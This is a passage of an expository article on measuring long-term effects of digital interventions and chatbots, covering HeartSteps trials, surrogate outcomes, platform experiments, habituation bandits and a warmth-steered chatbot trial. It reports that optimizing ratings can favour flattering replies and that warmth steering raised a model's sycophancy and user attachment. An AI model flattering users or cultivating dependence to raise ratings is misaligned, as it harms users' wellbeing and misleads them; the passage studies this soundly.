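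The proximal analysis leaves out this harm because it considers only the moments when people are available. Where messages also tire people, the two harms partly offset each other, since a message the app can't send doesn't add to the burden. The DCEE also accounts for people who are unavailable because they are already out walking, since the extra walking is reflected in the final outcome.

### HeartSteps in week six

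*Distal Causal Excursion Effects* applies the method to data from 37 HeartSteps participants. The distal outcome is average daily step count in week six, used as a proxy for a walking habit. The analysis covers suggestions from the first five weeks, which leaves 175 of the 210 decision points.

On average, one suggestion raised the week-six figure by an estimated 69 steps a day (95% confidence interval −107 to 245). A second analysis allowed the effect to change linearly over the study. The estimated effect was 344 steps a day for the first suggestion (−74 to 761), falling by 3.4 steps at each later decision point (−7.5 to 0.7). All three intervals include zero. In a third analysis, which used a flexible curve instead of a line, the estimated effect rose until the end of the first week, then fell to zero around the end of the second.

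The intervals are wide because each participant has only one final outcome, so differences between people no longer cancel out as they did in the proximal analysis. The estimate of the average effect depends largely on chance differences in how many suggestions people got. Participants were available about 80% of the time, so each could expect 84 suggestions in five weeks, give or take about six. The analysis is roughly a comparison of week-six walking between people who happened to get 90 suggestions and people who happened to get 78. With 37 people, ordinary differences in how much they walk can easily obscure any effect of the extra suggestions.

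The estimate of 69 is also hard to believe. If the effects of separate suggestions added up, five weeks of them would have raised daily walking by about 7,000 steps ($0.6 \times 175 \times 69$). The true average effect is probably much closer to zero.

The article interprets the downward trend as a sign that early prompts do more to build a habit, and recommends concentrating support at the start. It suggests that some people later stopped needing prompts and others stopped paying attention to them. This is plausible, and the immediate response to suggestions also faded over the six weeks. But the interval for the trend includes zero, so the recommendation is a hypothesis to test in another trial.

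HeartSteps also kept sending random suggestions during week six, so the outcome doesn't show how much people walk without the app. An early suggestion might have taught someone to act on notifications, which would raise their week-six step count even if the extra walking ended when the notifications did. A trial could test whether the extra walking lasts without notifications by ending the suggestions after week five while participants keep wearing the wristband.

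*Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (Qian, 2025) uses the same data to estimate how much of the effect runs through the steps people take in the half hour after a suggestion. The direct part is the effect on week six that would remain if the suggestion arrived but the person took only as many steps in that half hour as they would have taken without it. The indirect part is the rest. Averaged over five weeks, the indirect part was 25 steps a day (−3 to 53) and the direct part was 32 (−110 to 174). For the first suggestion, the indirect part was 73 steps a day (26 to 120), and it declined significantly over the study.

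That interval excludes zero, unlike those for the overall effect, but the result depends on a stronger assumption. The software randomized the suggestions but not the walking that followed, and fitter or keener people probably walk more both in any given half hour and in week six. The analysis adjusts only for steps in the previous half hour and for being at home or at work, which may not remove that difference. The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. A first-day suggestion added about 167 steps in the next half hour, and those steps would have to lead to about 500 more over the whole of week six.

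### Learning a decision rule from the final outcome

Even with good estimates for single decision points, designers would still have to work out a decision rule. Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie (2026), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes*, search directly for the rule with the best expected final outcome.

Their method starts from the records of an MRT. It needs the situation at each decision point, whether the app sent a message, and one final outcome per person. It also needs the sending probabilities, which an MRT supplies by design. The designers choose which features of the situation the rule may use, and they set limits on how rarely or how often it may send. The method then produces a formula for the probability of sending a message in situation $s$:

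$$P(\text{send}\mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta^{\top} b(s)}}$$

Here $b(s)$ lists the chosen features, and $\theta$ contains the weights that the method learns. If an app for people quitting smoking had a positive weight on negative mood, it would send more prompts when people feel bad. The method also estimates the expected final outcome for every permitted $\theta$, with a confidence band, so designers can see how much worse the expected outcome would be under a different rule.

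The rule keeps some randomness partly because occasional messages at times when a fixed rule would never send one may help keep people engaged. The method needs no discount factor because the rule is judged on one final outcome instead of a stream of rewards. If the features include whether the app sent the previous message, the method could in principle find something close to the every-other-message rule from the burden example.

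The main difficulty is the large number of decision points. To estimate how a new rule would have performed, the method gives more weight to participants whose messages happened to resemble what the rule would have sent. At each decision point, it multiplies a participant's weight by the probability of the actual choice under the new rule, divided by the probability of that choice in the trial. If the trial sent messages half the time and the new rule would send them 90% of the time, each message multiplies the weight by 1.8 and each decision not to send one multiplies it by 0.2. After 50 decision points, a participant who got 30 messages counts 59,049 times as much as one who got 25, so one or two participants can decide the result.

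Wolf and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the new rule with the trial's probabilities, which they call *tilting*. At decision point $t$ out of $T$, the new rule gets a weight of $(t/T)^{\alpha}$ and the trial's probabilities get the rest. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the early decisions closer to what the trial did. The estimates become more stable, but they are for a slightly different rule from the one the designers asked about. This form of tilting follows the new rule most closely at late decision points, which would be the wrong choice if early messages matter most, as the HeartSteps estimates tentatively suggest. Wolf and colleagues note that designers could follow the new rule more closely at early decision points instead.

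They tested the method only on simulated trials and didn't analyse data from their motivating example, a real ten-day trial with people trying to quit smoking, which allowed up to six random draws a day. In the simulations, the rule had one weight to learn, between −0.73 and 0.73, for how strongly negative mood should affect the chance of a prompt. With 1,000 participants, 50 decision points and known sending probabilities, the typical (root mean squared) error in the weight was 0.24 without tilting and 0.07 with it. With 100 participants, the errors were 0.63 and 0.48. Even with tilting, the error was about a third of the permitted range, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the best value only 86% of the time. HeartSteps had 37 participants and 175 decision points to analyse, so a trial of that size would probably be too small to learn even this one-weight rule.

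## Why a short-term gain may not become a long-term benefit

Few developers have enough participants to estimate long-term effects directly, so most choose actions by their short-term effects and assume that long-term benefits will follow. Qian and colleagues give three reasons why they may not: the designers may be wrong about how the short-term effect leads to the long-term one, the short-term gain may be too small to matter, or people may compensate for it later. An action can also harm the long-term outcome through a separate causal path, or take the place of something better.

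### Where the link can fail

A short-video platform ran a campaign to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to get some rest. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared randomly chosen users who got the boost with users who didn't. During the campaign week, the boosted group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its overall use was 2.18% higher, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

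The reminders reached viewers, but the designers were wrong to expect that seeing one would make people put the phone down. Luo and colleagues think that the platform's recommendation software had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted, and that when those users watched the reminders, the software learned about this preference and kept serving related videos. The randomization establishes that the reminders increased use, but the evidence for this explanation is less direct, such as changes in what the feeds contained afterwards.

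The gain from HeartSteps may be too small to produce a long-term benefit. At 35 steps per suggestion and about 2.4 suggestions a day, the app added about 84 steps a day, or roughly a minute of walking. That seems unlikely to improve anyone's heart health unless the short walks become a habit. Effects can also shrink with repetition. Households that received monthly reports on their energy use cut consumption after the first report, but the effect was much smaller after a few more (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2020, *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation*).

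Qian and colleagues say that someone who walks after a suggestion may compensate by walking less at other times, though they did not observe this. Online platforms have a similar problem with *pull-forward effects*, where a change only brings forward something that people would have done anyway. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, lists these among the reasons why effects change over time. The HeartSteps wristbands recorded steps minute by minute, so researchers could look for compensation by comparing whole days instead of half hours. But this would be a weak check, because such a small gain is hard to detect in a day's total.

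Harm came about differently at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, where engineers deliberately made search results less relevant for some users. Sigerson and colleagues report that these users put more effort into refining their queries, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A team that judged the search engine by queries per visit would probably have counted the change as a success, and would not have noticed the loss of confidence until people stopped returning.

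Displacement is harder to detect because the harm lies in something that didn't happen. A chat about a quarrel with a friend can be pleasant and mildly useful, yet leave the user worse off if it replaces talking to that friend. Ratings of the chat can't reveal this. To estimate what users would otherwise have done, researchers have to compare them with a group that didn't have the assistant. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, made this comparison in a trial of an AI-powered app in Mexico. Access to the app made participants 35% more likely to have attended psychotherapy in the past month, although a common worry about such apps is that people will use them instead of seeing a therapist.

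### How a good predictor can give the wrong answer

A *surrogate* is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome that is slow or expensive to observe. A measurement can predict that outcome well and still be a poor surrogate, as the following invented example shows.

Suppose a chatbot has two styles for answering people who have quarrelled with a friend. In the questioning style, it asks how the friend saw things, and in the agreeing style, it takes the user's side. Half of the users have had a mild quarrel and half a serious one. All of them rate the reply from 1 to 7 and fill in the WHO-5 wellbeing questionnaire a month later. To keep the example simple, users with the same kind of quarrel who get the same style of reply all give the same answers.

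| | Questioning: rating | Questioning: wellbeing | Agreeing: rating | Agreeing: wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild quarrel | 5 | 70 | 7 | 66 |
| Serious quarrel | 3 | 50 | 5 | 46 |
| Average | 4 | 60 | 6 | 56 |

Under either style, users who give higher ratings have higher wellbeing a month later. But the agreeing style raises every rating by two points and lowers every user's wellbeing by four.

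Suppose the company has used only the questioning style. In its records, each extra rating point goes with 10 more points of wellbeing. An analyst who assumes the same relationship holds for the agreeing style would predict that its two extra rating points mean 20 more points of wellbeing.

The predicted gain of 20 is wrong for two reasons. First, most of the relationship between ratings and wellbeing in the records comes from how serious the quarrels were. People with mild quarrels give higher ratings and also recover better, whatever the chatbot does. If liking a reply adds only one point of wellbeing for each rating point, an analyst who adjusted perfectly for the seriousness of the quarrel would predict a gain of 2. Second, taking the user's side makes an apology less likely, and the damage to the friendship lowers wellbeing by six points. The total effect is therefore $2 - 6 = -4$. Better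 adjustment brings the prediction closer to the truth, but it still has the wrong sign.

Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment raises the surrogate, and the surrogate is positively associated with the outcome, but the treatment lowers the outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) uses a stricter definition, in which the surrogate must have a positive causal effect on the outcome. The invented example meets this definition too, since liking the reply does a little good. So a developer can't rule out the paradox by showing that satisfied users are better off, or even that satisfaction itself is good for them.

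### The Prentice criterion and the surrogate index

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that a surrogate should meet. Once researchers know the surrogate $S$, knowing which treatment $A$ a person received should tell them nothing more about the outcome $Y$:

$$Y \perp A \mid S$$

The example fails this test because a user who gives a rating of 5 will have a wellbeing score of 70 if the chatbot used the questioning style, but 46 if it used the agreeing style.

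*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) splits the condition into two requirements. The treatment's whole effect must pass through the surrogate, and nothing unrecorded may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. The second requirement matters even when the first holds. Suppose a redesign makes an app more engaging, and enthusiastic users are both more engaged and more likely to stay. Among equally engaged users, those with the old design must on average be more enthusiastic, because they reached the same engagement without the redesign's help. They will therefore stay longer, so knowing which design someone had still helps predict how long they stay.

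A single measurement will rarely capture everything a treatment does. Susan Athey and colleagues therefore proposed combining many short-term measurements into a *surrogate index*, which is a prediction of the long-term outcome. Researchers first use older data to estimate the average outcome for people with given short-term measurements $S$ and background characteristics $X$:

$$\mu(s,x) = E[\,Y \mid S = s,\; X = x\,]$$

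They then run a short randomized experiment, calculate $\mu$ for each participant, and compare the averages of the two groups:

$$E[\,\mu(S,X) \mid A = 1\,] - E[\,\mu(S,X) \mid A = 0\,]$$

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this estimate:

- Nothing unrecorded influences both the treatment and the results in the new experiment. Randomization takes care of this.
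- The Prentice condition holds among people with the same background characteristics.
- People with the same short-term measurements and background have the same average outcome in the old data and in the new experiment.

For the chatbot, an index built only from ratings would give the analyst's wrong answer of 20. Adding the seriousness of the quarrel to $X$ and the user's intention to apologise to $S$ would make the second assumption more believable. But the company would also need old data that included these measurements and a wellbeing score taken some weeks later.

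The index can work well when the outcome is money. In the marketing experiment behind *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues add that the experiment had low statistical power to compare targeting by the index with targeting by the true long-term outcome, so it may have missed a difference between the two. They also cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, where several methods based on observational data gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify's recommendation software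 learns from early signs of 60-day engagement.

### Why optimizing a surrogate can break it

A correlation in past data describes the variation that existed at the time. Training a system to raise the surrogate changes that variation. Suppose, again with invented quantities, that replies differ in helpfulness $H$ and flattery $F$, and that the two vary independently. Users reward both with higher ratings, but only helpfulness is good for them:

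$$\text{rating} = H + F, \qquad \text{wellbeing} = H - F$$

The correlation between rating and wellbeing is then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(H) - \operatorname{Var}(F)}{\operatorname{Var}(H) + \operatorname{Var}(F)}.$$

Early in training, replies differ mostly in how helpful they are. If the variance of $H$ is 9 and that of $F$ is 1, the correlation is 0.8, and ratings look like an excellent surrogate. If training then makes almost every reply as helpful as the model can manage, so that the variance of $H$ drops to 0.25, the correlation becomes −0.6. Users still rate replies the same way, but the highest-rated replies are now mostly the most flattering ones.

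A participant in the workshop gave an example of what platforms call *metric gaming*. Past experiments might show that changes which raise engagement on day 7 also raise it on day 60. A team could then raise the day-7 figure by sending a notification every seven days. Because the notifications don't affect people's reasons for staying, higher engagement on day 7 would no longer predict higher engagement on day 60. Health systems can have the same problem. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that software trained to shorten hospital stays may learn to discharge patients too early.

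Sometimes short-term and long-term results correlate across experiments even when the treatments have no effect. Sigerson and colleagues suggest taking data from old experiments and randomly reshuffling who was in which group, so that no treatment has any effect. The differences in short-term and long-term metrics still correlate across these fake experiments, because a group that happens to contain more keen users will score higher on both. A team that checks its surrogate by plotting the results of many small experiments can mistake this pattern for evidence that short-term gains predict long-term ones. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and compare the short-term effect in one half with the long-term effect in the other.

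### What Google and Facebook found

Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether showing people more ads, or worse ones, would teach them to ignore ads. A long A/B test can't answer this by itself. People shown more ads will click a different number of them simply because their pages are different, and that immediate effect is much larger than any slow change in their habits.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe two solutions in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. The simpler one is a *post-period*, in which both groups see identical pages after months of different treatment. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they experienced before. However, the team learns nothing until the treatment ends.

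The second solution lets the team follow the change as it happens. Google recognises browsers by small files called cookies. One set of browsers gets the new version of the page every day. Each day, the software also shows the new version, for that day only, to a fresh random set from a large pool that normally gets the old version. Both sets get the same pages that day, but only the first has been getting the new version daily.

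*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports on ten changes to the number of ads and how the system ranked them. Over the following weeks, people's willingness to click rose or fell and then levelled off, along roughly exponential curves with similar learning rates. The paper attributes these shifts to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked before. Relevant ads with good landing pages made people more likely to click in future, while poor ones made them less likely.

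Google then halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, and the team reports that this was good for both users and the business. Short A/B tests could have supported the opposite decision, since more ads bring in more money at first. This is the company's own account, and the team had few data points because each took about three months to collect. The experiments also measured clicks on ads, which are a poor measure of whether users were better off in any wider sense.

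Facebook tested notifications in an experiment that lasted more than a year. It filtered them so that people got only the relevant ones. According to Sigerson and colleagues, time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. A test lasting a few weeks would have counted against the change. The workshop paper gives two further reversals that involved the quality of content:

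| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Higher than control after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Higher than the comparison group after three months |

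Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has also tried to work out which notifications are worth sending. Meta (2022) describes an experiment that randomly sent or dropped each Instagram notification, much as a micro-randomized trial would, to estimate what each one adds. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports fewer notifications a day and a higher click-through rate. The higher rate is weak evidence of a benefit, because click-through rate is clicks divided by notifications, and dropping notifications that people rarely click will raise it even if total clicks fall.

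These reversals seem to be unusual. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, but found none. Most workshop participants thought the published literature overstates reversals because they make interesting reading. Changes in the size of an effect are more common. When Pinterest added badges, the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. In the Pandora experiment, the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between two months and one year.

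A chatbot's ratings may not agree with users' wellbeing 95% of the time, because a rating and a wellbeing score measure different things. Platforms usually compare the same metric at two times, such as viewing this month and viewing next month. They also tend to stop experiments when early results are very bad, so they have little data on what would have happened later. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

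### Falling use and lasting benefit in Mexico

The Mexican trial shows the opposite mismatch, in which a short-term measure falls even though the benefit lasts. Angelucci and colleagues recruited 1,964 women with at least mild psychological distress and randomly assigned half of them to get free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy with a mood diary and guided exercises. The control group waited six months for access.

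In the first week, 82% of the women offered the app used it. The figure fell to 56% in week 4, 36% in week 8 and 10% in week 26. Average use over the six months was about four hours. A product team would probably conclude from these numbers that the app had failed.

By contrast, most of the improvement in the women's mental health lasted. An index of depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing improved by about 0.30 standard deviations after one and two months, and the improvement was still 0.25 after six. Across the three surveys, 50% of the treatment group had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the control group. Severe depression and severe anxiety also became less common. Some other benefits faded. An index of healthy behaviours, including exercise and fewer missed work days, was up by 0.32 standard deviations after one month and by 0.19 after six.

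A second randomization tested whether continued use mattered. After three months, some of the treatment group kept full access for another three, while the rest kept only the mood diary. Longer access raised use by 39% but brought no detectable extra benefit. The women whose mental health improved most were also not the heaviest users. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that people learned useful practices early and kept using them without the app. At two and six months, women in the treatment group more often used techniques the app recommends, such as breathing exercises and sleep routines.

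If Mindsurf had learned from use, it would have been rewarded for use that brought no measurable gain after the third month. Participants' weekly choice of a happy, neutral or sad emoji was a much better immediate signal, and it correlated strongly with the longer questionnaires. Women with access to the app were 10 percentage points more likely to pick the happy emoji in week 1, and about 20 points more likely in weeks 4 to 6. The difference then narrowed but remained positive.

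Most of the outcomes are self-reported, and participants knew whether they had the app, so some of the improvement could come from expectations or a wish to please. In one of several checks for this, the researchers told some participants the main hypothesis, and the effects were no larger. This makes a wish to please a less likely explanation, but without a placebo app, the trial can't separate the effect of Mindsurf's content from the effect of being offered help.

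### When immediate signals are good guides

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together are sufficient to rule out the surrogate paradox. $S^1$ and $Y^1$ denote a person's surrogate and outcome with the treatment, and $S^0$ and $Y^0$ denote the same without it.

1. Under either treatment, people with a higher surrogate are at least as likely to have a good outcome.
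2. The treatment doesn't make high values of the surrogate less likely: $P(S^1 > s) \ge P(S^0 > s)$ for every $s$.
3. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment doesn't make good outcomes less likely: $P(Y^1 > y \mid S^1 = s) \ge P(Y^0 > y \mid S^0 = s)$.

The invented chatbot meets the first two conditions but fails the third, since a rating of 5 goes with much lower wellbeing under the agreeing style. A short experiment can check only the second condition. For the other two, the developer needs some data on the later outcome or a good reason to believe they hold. Even a few long experiments can show whether a surrogate would have led to the right decisions, though mainly for changes similar to those tested.

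For some tasks, there is good reason to trust a user's immediate reaction. Suppose someone asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula, pastes it in and compares the total with one they already know. Their rating then reflects whether the formula worked, which is most of what they wanted. A flattering tone may raise the rating a little, but it can't make a wrong total match. The rating is less reliable when the user can't see part of the result, as with a program that runs correctly today but has a security flaw.

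Whether a short-term gain becomes a long-term benefit also depends on the user's purpose. An accountant who needs a total by noon and a student learning to write spreadsheet formulas may both give the same answer a thumbs-up. The answer finishes the accountant's job, but the student may have skipped the practice that the exercise was meant to provide.

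## Habituation, burden and wanting without liking

People often respond less to a message the more often they get it, as HeartSteps users did over six weeks. How a designer should respond depends on the cause. If people have stopped noticing the message, new wording may help. If the interruptions annoy them, the app should send fewer. If they now take a walk at lunchtime without a reminder, the app has achieved its purpose.

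### Why responses fade

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to a stimulus caused by its repetition. Someone who ignores walking suggestions because it is dark outside or because their legs are tired has not habituated. Habituation is also fairly specific to the stimulus, so a person who no longer notices one message may still respond to a different one.

Four other processes can produce the same falling curve. *Burden* is the attention and effort an action demands of the user, or the annoyance it causes. Unlike a habituated user, who hardly notices the phone buzzing, a burdened user notices and resents it. *Novelty* gives a new app extra appeal that disappears once people know what it does, even if they have used it only a few times. *Satiation* means people have had enough of what is offered, such as walking or conversation, whatever they think of the message offering it. Finally,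 people may have formed a habit or learned a skill, so a prompt adds nothing to what they already do.

Researchers can distinguish these processes by pausing the messages, changing them, or ending them while still measuring the behaviour. If only one process is at work, they should expect roughly the following.

| Cause of the weaker response | Response after a pause | Response to a new kind of message | Behaviour once messages end |
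|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Recovers | Recovers | Returns to its old level |
| Burden | Recovers, unless the person has muted the app | Stays weak | Returns to its old level |
| Novelty has worn off | Stays weak | Rises briefly | Returns to its old level |
| Satiation | Recovers | Stays weak if the message offers the same thing | Returns to its old level |
| A habit or skill has formed | Stays weak | Stays weak | Keeps its gains |

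In practice, several of these processes can happen at once. Still, use fell in the Mindsurf trial while the benefit lasted, which fits a learned skill much better than habituation.

Micro-randomized trials provide little evidence about pauses because long ones rarely happen by chance. In HeartSteps, each of the day's five random draws had a 0.4 chance of sending nothing, so a participant who was always available would go a whole day without a suggestion only about once in a hundred days ($0.4^5 \approx 0.01$). Researchers who want to measure recovery have to schedule the pauses.

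### A bandit in which messages wear out and recover

An ordinary bandit algorithm assumes that an action's average payoff in a given situation stays the same however often the software has used it. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Mintz, Aswani and colleagues, 2017) replaces this assumption with a model called ROGUE ("reducing or gaining unknown efficacy"), in which an action's payoff falls with use and recovers with rest.

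Each action $a$, such as a type of message, has a hidden state $x_{a,t}$, which can be thought of as its freshness at time $t$. Let $\pi_{a,t}$ be 1 if the software uses the action at time $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. Freshness then changes according to

$$x_{a,t+1} = \operatorname{proj}_{\mathcal X}\big(A_a x_{a,t} + B_a \pi_{a,t} + K_a\big).$$

$A_a$ sets how much of today's freshness carries over to tomorrow. $K_a$ is the daily recovery, and $B_a$ is the change in freshness from using the action, which is negative for an action that wears out. The projection keeps freshness within fixed limits, for example between 0 and 1. The expected payoff is a function $g(\theta_a, x_{a,t})$ of freshness and of $\theta_a$, the part of the action's appeal that doesn't change.

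Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app has one walking suggestion and each day either sends it or sends nothing. Sending it adds $100x$ steps, where $x$ is the suggestion's freshness and equals 1 when it is completely fresh. Sending nothing adds no steps. With $A = 0.5$, $B = -0.4$ and $K = 0.5$, freshness becomes $0.5x + 0.1$ after a day with a suggestion and $0.5x + 0.5$ after a day without one.

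| Extra steps | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Long-run daily average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send every day | 100 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 23 | 20 |
| Send every other day | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 37 |

A system that always picks today's best action sends a suggestion whenever doing so would add steps that day. On day 2 the suggestion would add 60 steps, so the system sends it. The gain never drops below 20, so the system sends a suggestion every day and ends up with little more than half the steps it could have gained from half as many messages. As with the lunchtime and evening messages earlier, better information wouldn't help, because the system would still choose based on today's steps alone.

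Variety can partly make up for this short-sightedness. Suppose the app has two equally good suggestions, and using one doesn't weaken the other. If the app picks the more effective one each day, it will alternate between them, because the one it didn't use the day before has had time to recover its effect. It then gets about 73 steps every day. This works only if people are habituating to a particular message. If they are tired of interruptions in general, both messages lose their effect together.

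ROGUE-UCB, the algorithm that Mintz and colleagues propose, also picks the action that looks best today. At each step it uses past responses to estimate $\theta_a$ and the starting freshness of every action, then uses the equation above to calculate how fresh each action is now. It chooses the action with the highest plausible reward, so it sometimes tries actions it knows little about. This can work well when there are several messages to rotate, but in the example, where there is only one suggestion, the algorithm would learn how the suggestion loses its effect and still send it every day.

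Mintz and colleagues tested ROGUE-UCB on simulated patients modelled on data from a five-month weight-loss programme for people at risk of diabetes. The programme's app sent one message a day from five categories, such as knowledge, motivation and social support. Across 1,000 simulated days, the patients took about 1,000 more steps a day with ROGUE-UCB than with the next best algorithm. Three of the four other learning algorithms did no better than choosing a category at random, which gives patients some break from each category.

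The gain of 1,000 steps is probably an overestimate. The simulated patients habituated and recovered exactly as the algorithm assumes, and real people may not. Also, everyone in the original programme got the same message on the same day, so it is hard to separate the effect of a message from that of the weather or the day of the week.

An algorithm that avoids stale or weak messages creates a different problem for researchers, who may end up with too few observations of some messages to estimate their effects. Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, calculate how often a trial has to keep trying each option. They split the payoff into $Cx + D\theta$, where freshness $x$ varies from person to person and the lasting effect $\theta$ is the same for everyone. To detect a difference of $\Delta$ between an active message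 and no message, each must keep a probability of at least

$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{1+|A|}{1-|A|} + \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{N D^2 \Delta^2}\right)$$

when $|A|$ is between 0 and 1. $N$ is the number of people, $T$ the number of decision points, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the outcome, and $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ depend on the chosen error rates. Take a trial the size of HeartSteps, with 44 people who are available at all 210 decision points, and let $A$ be 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting effect of 0.1 standard deviations in a one-sided 5% test, researchers need about 31 observations of each option per person, or a probability of at least 15%. About three of those 31 are the price of not knowing how fresh the message was at the start. The formula treats the speed of wear and recovery as known, so a real trial, which would have to estimate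 it, would probably need more.

### Separating habituation from the immediate effect

Basse and colleagues take another approach, which doesn't need a model of how responses fade. Their experiment assigns people to different schedules. Some get the message on every day of the study, some never get it, and some get it on a single day $t$. The difference on day $t$ between people who always get the message and people who never do then splits into two parts:

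$$Y_t^{\text{always}} - Y_t^{\text{never}} = \underbrace{\big(Y_t^{\text{always}} - Y_t^{\text{only } t}\big)}_{\text{habituation effect}} + \underbrace{\big(Y_t^{\text{only } t} - Y_t^{\text{never}}\big)}_{\text{instantaneous effect}}$$

Each $Y$ is a group average. In the walking example, people who have had a suggestion every day take about 20 extra steps on day 10, while people getting their first suggestion that day take 100. The instantaneous effect is therefore 100 and the habituation effect is −80.

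The "habituation effect" includes everything that earlier messages did, not just habituation. Suppose the daily suggestions had also built a habit worth 90 steps a day. The "always" group would then take 110 extra steps and the habituation effect would be +10, even though the suggestion itself had become much less effective. A fourth group, whose messages end the day before, would show this by taking 90 extra steps without a message that day. Today's message would therefore add only 20 steps for people who have had one daily, compared with 100 for people who have had none.

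Basse and colleagues also calculate how many people to put on each schedule to minimize the largest possible error. In a 30-day experiment with 10,000 people, about 1,040 should always get the message and 1,040 should never get it. For each day from day 2 to day 30, another 273 should get it on that day only. The "always" and "never" groups are larger because researchers use them in every day's comparisons but use each single-day group only once. People waiting for their single message can also serve as controls until it arrives, which reduces the number who never get one.

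### Warm and cold chatbots over four weeks

So far, a fading response has meant that people do less of what a message asks. With a chatbot, people could also enjoy the conversations less but want them more. Psychologists call the pleasure of an experience *liking* and the drive to seek or continue it *wanting*. The two usually go together, but people with an addiction can pursue a drug that gives them less and less pleasure. Kirk and colleagues tested in a randomized trial whether this also happens with chatbots that try to form a relationship with the user.

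The 2,028 UK adults who signed up were representative of the census in age, gender and race. Every weekday for four weeks, they talked for five to ten minutes with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model whose weights Meta has published. The researchers controlled its warmth with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers they added to the model's internal activations to make its replies warmer, or subtracted to make them colder. They used five strengths, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with the unaltered model at 0, and assigned each participant to one at random. A warm, or "relationship-seeking", chatbot joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and took a personal interest in the user, while a cold one was formal and impersonal.

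The study also randomized whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or UK policy and, separately, whether the chatbot could access summaries of earlier conversations.

A written instruction to be warm or cold would have been simpler than steering, but participants could have undone it by asking for a different tone. In the researchers' tests, such requests barely changed the steered model at its strongest settings, but moved models with written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale. Steering also changed the model's sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts don't justify. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

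Unless otherwise stated, the results below compare the two warm settings with the two cold ones. Because the cold settings were deliberately cold, the differences may be larger than the effect of making an ordinary chatbot warmer.

### Liking

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. Their ratings of how helpful the chatbot was hardly differed between warm and cold versions at any stage.

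Only about half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the warm chatbots, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the trial. The rest came from the cold ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. A developer who chose between the two versions after one conversation would correctly pick the more engaging one but greatly overestimate its lead.

Kirk and colleagues call the decline habituation, but fading novelty would look much the same. The trial had no long pause, and no participant switched to a chatbot with a different manner. Participants had every weekend off, so higher ratings on Mondays would be some evidence of recovery, though two days may be too short to show it.

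Ratings were highest at a warmth strength of about +0.5 and lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. Worse writing is a less likely explanation, because a separate study with 297 people found little loss of coherence over this range. Attachment, described below, also peaked at moderate warmth, so developers who tuned a system for the highest ratings would end up near the setting that also makes people most attached. The researchers also used another language model to score the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a strength of 0.28, and the scores had been rising each year.

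### Wanting

The main measure of wanting was a weekly rating, from 0 to 100, of how much participants agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations had finished. The researchers call this *separation distress*, and it was 6 points higher with the warm chatbots. People who used the warm chatbots also rated feeling understood 10 points higher, and were slightly more willing to rely on the chatbot and confide in it.

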